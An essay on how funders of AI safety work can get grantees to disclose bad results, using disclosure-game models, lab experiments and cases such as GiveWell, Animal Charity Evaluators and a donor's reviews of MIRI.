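Writing a report takes staff time, and publishing it may be embarrassing. Smith traces the version of the argument with a disclosure cost to a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia. Suppose disclosure costs each grantee 10 points, or $10,000, and call the quality at which a grantee doesn't mind either way *t*. If it discloses, it keeps *t* − 10. If it stays silent, it joins all the grantees below *t*, whose average quality is *t*/2. The two are equal when

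*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Grantees below 20 therefore stay silent. A grantee at 15 would have 5 points left after the deduction for a report, but gets 10 by staying silent.

If the funder adds a bonus of 5 points for disclosing, the equation becomes *t* − 10 + 5 = *t*/2, and the threshold falls to 10. A bonus of 10 would offset the whole loss from disclosing, and everyone would disclose.

The funder pays a $5,000 bonus to each of 90 grantees, 80 of whom would have disclosed anyway, so it spends $450,000 on ten extra reports. If it offered the bonus only to grantees below 20, it would get the same ten for $50,000. But it would be strange for a funder to arrange for a grantee at 19 to end up with $14,000 and one at 21 with $11,000.

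### Grantees with no evidence

Even when disclosure is free, people with bad news can still hide among people who have no news. Ronald Dye and others showed this from 1985 onwards, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains. The problem is probably common in AI safety. A policy group that briefed 40 legislators may not know whether it changed a single vote, and a funder can't tell it apart from a group that checked and found it had changed none, but didn't say so.

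Suppose there are 200 grantees, and half of them have no evidence about their own quality. Those 100 average 50. Of the 100 who do have evidence, everyone below *t* stays silent, which adds *t* grantees with an average of *t*/2. The funder's estimate for a silent grantee is the average of the two groups, and the threshold is the point where that estimate equals *t*:

(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*) = *t*

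About 41 grantees hide bad results and about 59 publish. The concealment reduces the payment to the 100 grantees with nothing to publish to about $41,000 each, although their work is worth $50,000 on average.

The threshold depends heavily on how many grantees lack evidence:

| Grantees with no evidence | Those with evidence stay silent below | Share of all grantees who publish |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
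| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 46 | 13% |

A funder can get grantees to disclose more by paying them at the start of a grant to collect evidence of their results. It might give a training programme $5,000 to survey its former students a year after they leave. The funder would then know to expect results, and would notice if they never appeared.

The funder could also fine grantees for staying silent. When everyone has evidence and disclosure costs 10, a fine of 5 has the same effect on the threshold as a bonus of 5, and the funder doesn't have to pay anyone. But the fine also hits grantees who have no evidence. If half of grantees have none and disclosure is free, a fine of 5 lowers the threshold only from 41 to about 37, and takes roughly another $5,000 from each of the 100 honest grantees without evidence. A research group that keeps a dangerous result secret would also have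 to pay the fine. If the funder exempted such groups, everyone with a bad result would have a reason to claim it was dangerous.

### Readers who trust silence

Unravelling also requires the funder to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to show it to another. Informed players mostly showed favourable information and withheld the rest. On average, they also correctly predicted how the other players would react to silence. Many of those other players were too trusting, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

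In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, suppose the funder expects 30 from a silent grantee, however many stay silent. Only grantees above 40 now gain by disclosing, so 40 stay silent instead of 20. The silent grantees' true average is 20, so the funder overpays them by $400,000 in total.

Professional grantmakers may be warier of silence than participants in laboratory experiments, and in a field this small they hear about some failures from friends. But they rarely get the repeated feedback that Jin and colleagues found important. A grantmaker may wait three years to learn whether a silent research group had anything to hide, and by then has made dozens of other grants.

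VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand "the sound of silence". A funder could cheaply do the same for other donors by adding a column for final reports to its public list of grants. The column would show the date each report was due and the word "missing" if it had not arrived, so other donors would not have to notice the gap themselves.

### When honest reports look like bad ones

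Readers can misjudge what an organisation reports as well as what it withholds. In *Responsible Transparency Consumption* (2016), Jeff Kaufman, a donor who publishes his own giving and spending, observed that people rarely volunteer how a decision turned out unless they have some other goal, and that their accounts usually contain only respectable reasons. He worried that if a more honest organisation admits a failure nobody knew about and readers attack it, it will admit less next time, and so will others who were watching.

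Kaufman thought harsh reactions to reported failures could end a weak norm of reporting them, but mattered less where the norm was already strong. If every organisation reports its failures, harsh readers won't stop the practice, and readers can learn something when one organisation has a failure to report and another doesn't.

One reader of the post added that even kind readers can misjudge someone who writes accurately. People who write job references tend to exaggerate, and employers adjust for it, so a candidate accurately described as "reliable" rather than "extremely reliable" looks worse than they are.

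The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose a funder takes 20 points off every grantee's self-reported score to correct for salesmanship. A grantee whose work is worth 60 and who reports 60 gets a rating of 40, while a grantee with equally good work who reports 80 gets the correct rating of 60. The first grantee loses $20,000 by being honest, and a $5,000 bonus for publishing a report would cover only a quarter of that loss.

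A smaller discount doesn't solve this if only some grantees exaggerate. If half the grantees add 20 points and the funder takes 10 off everyone, a true 60 becomes 50 when reported honestly and 70 when exaggerated. If the funder takes off nothing because nearly everyone is honest, the first grantee to exaggerate gains the full 20. The reader of Kaufman's post also thought that exaggeration works best when people expect honesty.

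Funders discount grantees' claims as a substitute for checking them. A funder who asks a fellowship how the year went has to correct for much more salesmanship than one who asks how many of last year's twelve fellows now work in research and for permission to contact three of them.

### Two charity evaluators

GiveWell, whose mistake page many organisations copied, also requires the charities it recommends to share detailed information about their work and let it publish a review that covers their weaknesses. In return, a recommendation can bring a charity tens of millions of dollars a year. If a charity withdrew, GiveWell published a note about it, so donors could at least see that the charity had chosen not to disclose.

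This arrangement works partly because GiveWell recommends programmes with countable results, such as the number of children who sleep under a mosquito net. In Dye's terms, few of its candidates can plausibly say that they have no evidence, whereas many AI safety groups can.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which does similar work for animal charities, pays charities that it reviews but doesn't recommend. According to its *Charity Handbook 2025* (2025), each receives at least $2,000 as compensation for its time, provided it made a "good faith effort" to work towards publication. This payment resembles the cheaper bonus in the example above, because it goes only to charities that have less to gain from being open.

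Recommended charities receive far more than the participation grant. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Past Distributions* records that ten of them shared $1,897,538 in February 2026, an average of about $190,000 each. Animal Welfare Observatory received only 3% of the total, but its $50,266 was 25 times the minimum participation grant.

*Announcing the Animal Charities Under Evaluation in 2025* reports that 43 organisations applied and 12 reached the final shortlist. Most of them presumably applied in the hope of a recommendation. The $2,000 matters later, when a charity that wasn't recommended has to decide whether to let people read about its weaknesses. By then it has already done much of the work, so even a small payment might persuade it. But $2,000 is too little if the review could put off a donor who gives $20,000 a year. Animal Charity Evaluators tells charities that a published review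 will still strengthen donors' trust, because it suggests that they care whether their work is effective.

### A donor who stopped giving to MIRI

AI safety had no evaluator like these, but for six years a pseudonymous donor called Larks wrote long, fairly blunt annual reviews of the field's organisations without pay. Larks compared each group's research with its budget and estimated how long its savings would last.

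The 2018 review came out a month after MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. The reviewer didn't want donors to pressure anyone into publishing something dangerous, but also didn't think people should get money merely for saying that their work was important and secret. A group might say the same if it had failed to produce anything, or if it enjoyed feeling that it had exciting secrets. Large donors could perhaps read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but the reviewer didn't know of any such arrangement at MIRI.

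The reviewer, who had given to MIRI for many years, decided not to donate. They wrote this conclusion in a simple letter-swapping code so that readers could make up their own minds first. They gave MIRI's lack of disclosure as the main reason, and also cited its large budget and ample reserves. They planned to donate to two groups that published more, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but didn't say how much they would give.

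In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 over two years to MIRI, which had little need for the money. The funder wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

Some readers thought the reviewer was wrong to hold MIRI's secrecy against it. One pointed out that hardly any outsiders had checked MIRI's research when it was public, and that the few who did mostly said they couldn't see why it would work. This reader trusted MIRI because of its general writing about AI and relied on its annual reports to learn how the research was going.

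The reviewer put little weight on organisations' opinions of their own success, reasoning that they mostly reflect how salesy the organisations are. That rule was reasonable, but it led the reviewer to largely ignore an honest warning in 2019, when MIRI wrote that progress had been slower than it expected. A year later MIRI announced that the research had largely failed.

Some evidence suggests that publishing once helped a grantee win funding. Two people in the same discussion recalled that Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's research until MIRI published a paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. One of them remembered that Open Philanthropy then made a substantial grant because it liked the paper. If that is right, one published result was worth far more to MIRI than any small donor's approval. But the funder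 was rewarding good research rather than candour about bad research.

Larks stopped after the sixth review. They were busy, they had many conflicts of interest, and large donors now supplied so much of the money that a small donor's choice made little difference. In the last review, Larks warned readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation covered, because another ethical obligation prevented them from disclosing all their conflicts. Someone suggested hiring a research assistant and writing for the large funders instead. By then, the reviews would have been more useful to those funders, who could have acted on them.

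A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded or failed and what they had cost. The commenter argued that other organisations have to answer such questions before funders who care about effectiveness will support them.

### The governance-documents proposal

In December 2025 WillPearson proposed that funders require each grantee, without offering extra money, to document how it makes decisions, including how it would notice that it was drifting away from its priorities. The proposal drew on clinical trials, which keep logs of decisions and safety checks, and space missions, where reviewers record their objections and how the team resolved them. WillPearson acknowledged never having worked in these fields and accepted that such records don't matter for most research.

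The best part of the idea is that the documents would, over time, form a shared library of objections and responses. A new team planning to publish a method for finding flaws in AI models could look up what earlier teams had worried about and what they did. But grantees would have to share the documents with each other, and some documents would contain the details that made a project risky.

WillPearson also thought that language models had made the paperwork easy, because they can suggest objections and draft the text in minutes. This is the weakest part of the argument, because if a model can write a convincing account of how a team resolves disagreements, a funder can no longer learn much from it about whether the team really resolves them. A dated note in which one researcher objects to an experiment and another answers is harder to fake and quicker to write.

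The post asked funders whether they would consider this for their 2026 grants, and had a score of +4 a day later. No funder is known to have taken it up. No AI safety funder appears to have announced a preference for open grantees either, although one could easily have added a line to its application form without attracting attention. Manifund comes closest by making applicants post their requests in public, but these requests cover what applicants plan to do, not what went wrong.

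### Paperwork and small groups

Openness requirements burden the smallest grantees most. Animal Charity Evaluators only considers charities that have enough staff to take part fully in an evaluation and revenue above a minimum. This makes sense for an evaluator that can study only about a dozen charities a year, but a funder that applied the same test would exclude the new groups that most need its money.

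AI safety funders currently ask little of grant applicants. *AI Safety Orgs Should Apply for Government Grants* describes the field as "absolutely spoiled" by its funders' sensible application forms. It cites a study in which Australian researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each government proposal. In an American study of astronomers and psychologists, a proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55.

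Nobody is suggesting that AI safety funders should copy this, but forms tend to get longer. Two days of writing about governance is a trivial part of the work on a $3 million grant, but a student with $10,000 for the summer would spend two of perhaps sixty days on it, partly answering questions about resolving disagreements that don't apply to someone working alone. A funder could ask for one page from anyone who receives less than $100,000, and keep the longer questions for organisations with staff to answer them.

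### Buying the wrong admissions

A bonus for candour also tends to encourage admissions of mainly minor faults. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of renewing a $300,000 grant, and the funder offers $10,000 for a frank retrospective. Admitting that it launched its website two months late might lower the team's chance of renewal by one percentage point, an expected loss of $3,000, so the bonus makes the admission worthwhile. Admitting that nobody can reproduce its main experiment might lower the chance to 60%, an expected loss of $90,000. The bonus only covers the expected loss from admissions that lower the chance by less than about three percentage points.

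A grantee paid to publish its mistakes can collect the money by admitting to a harmless one. Grantees will quickly learn which admissions funders receive well, such as having been too ambitious or having trusted a contractor for too long. They might even save a small, already corrected fault for the next report. A funder can make this harder by choosing which failure the grantee writes about. If the application promised thirty research placements and the fellowship produced four, the funder can require the grantee to explain the missing twenty-six.

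The funder can't promise to ignore bad news, because then it would keep paying for experiments that don't work. It could reduce the team's loss by guaranteeing, say, $75,000 to wind down or change direction if the team reports a serious failure and loses its renewal. In the example, this guarantee is worth $30,000 on average to a team that admits the failure, a third of what the admission costs it.

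Checking grants does more to encourage honesty. Suppose the funder pays an outsider to examine some grants closely. If the outsider has a 30% chance of discovering the hidden failure, and the funder refuses to renew when that happens, a team that stays silent can expect $189,000 on average instead of $270,000. With the original $10,000 bonus, a team that admits the failure can expect $190,000, so honesty pays very slightly more even without the guarantee. In this example, the check could be as simple as asking for the team's code and rerunning its main experiment.
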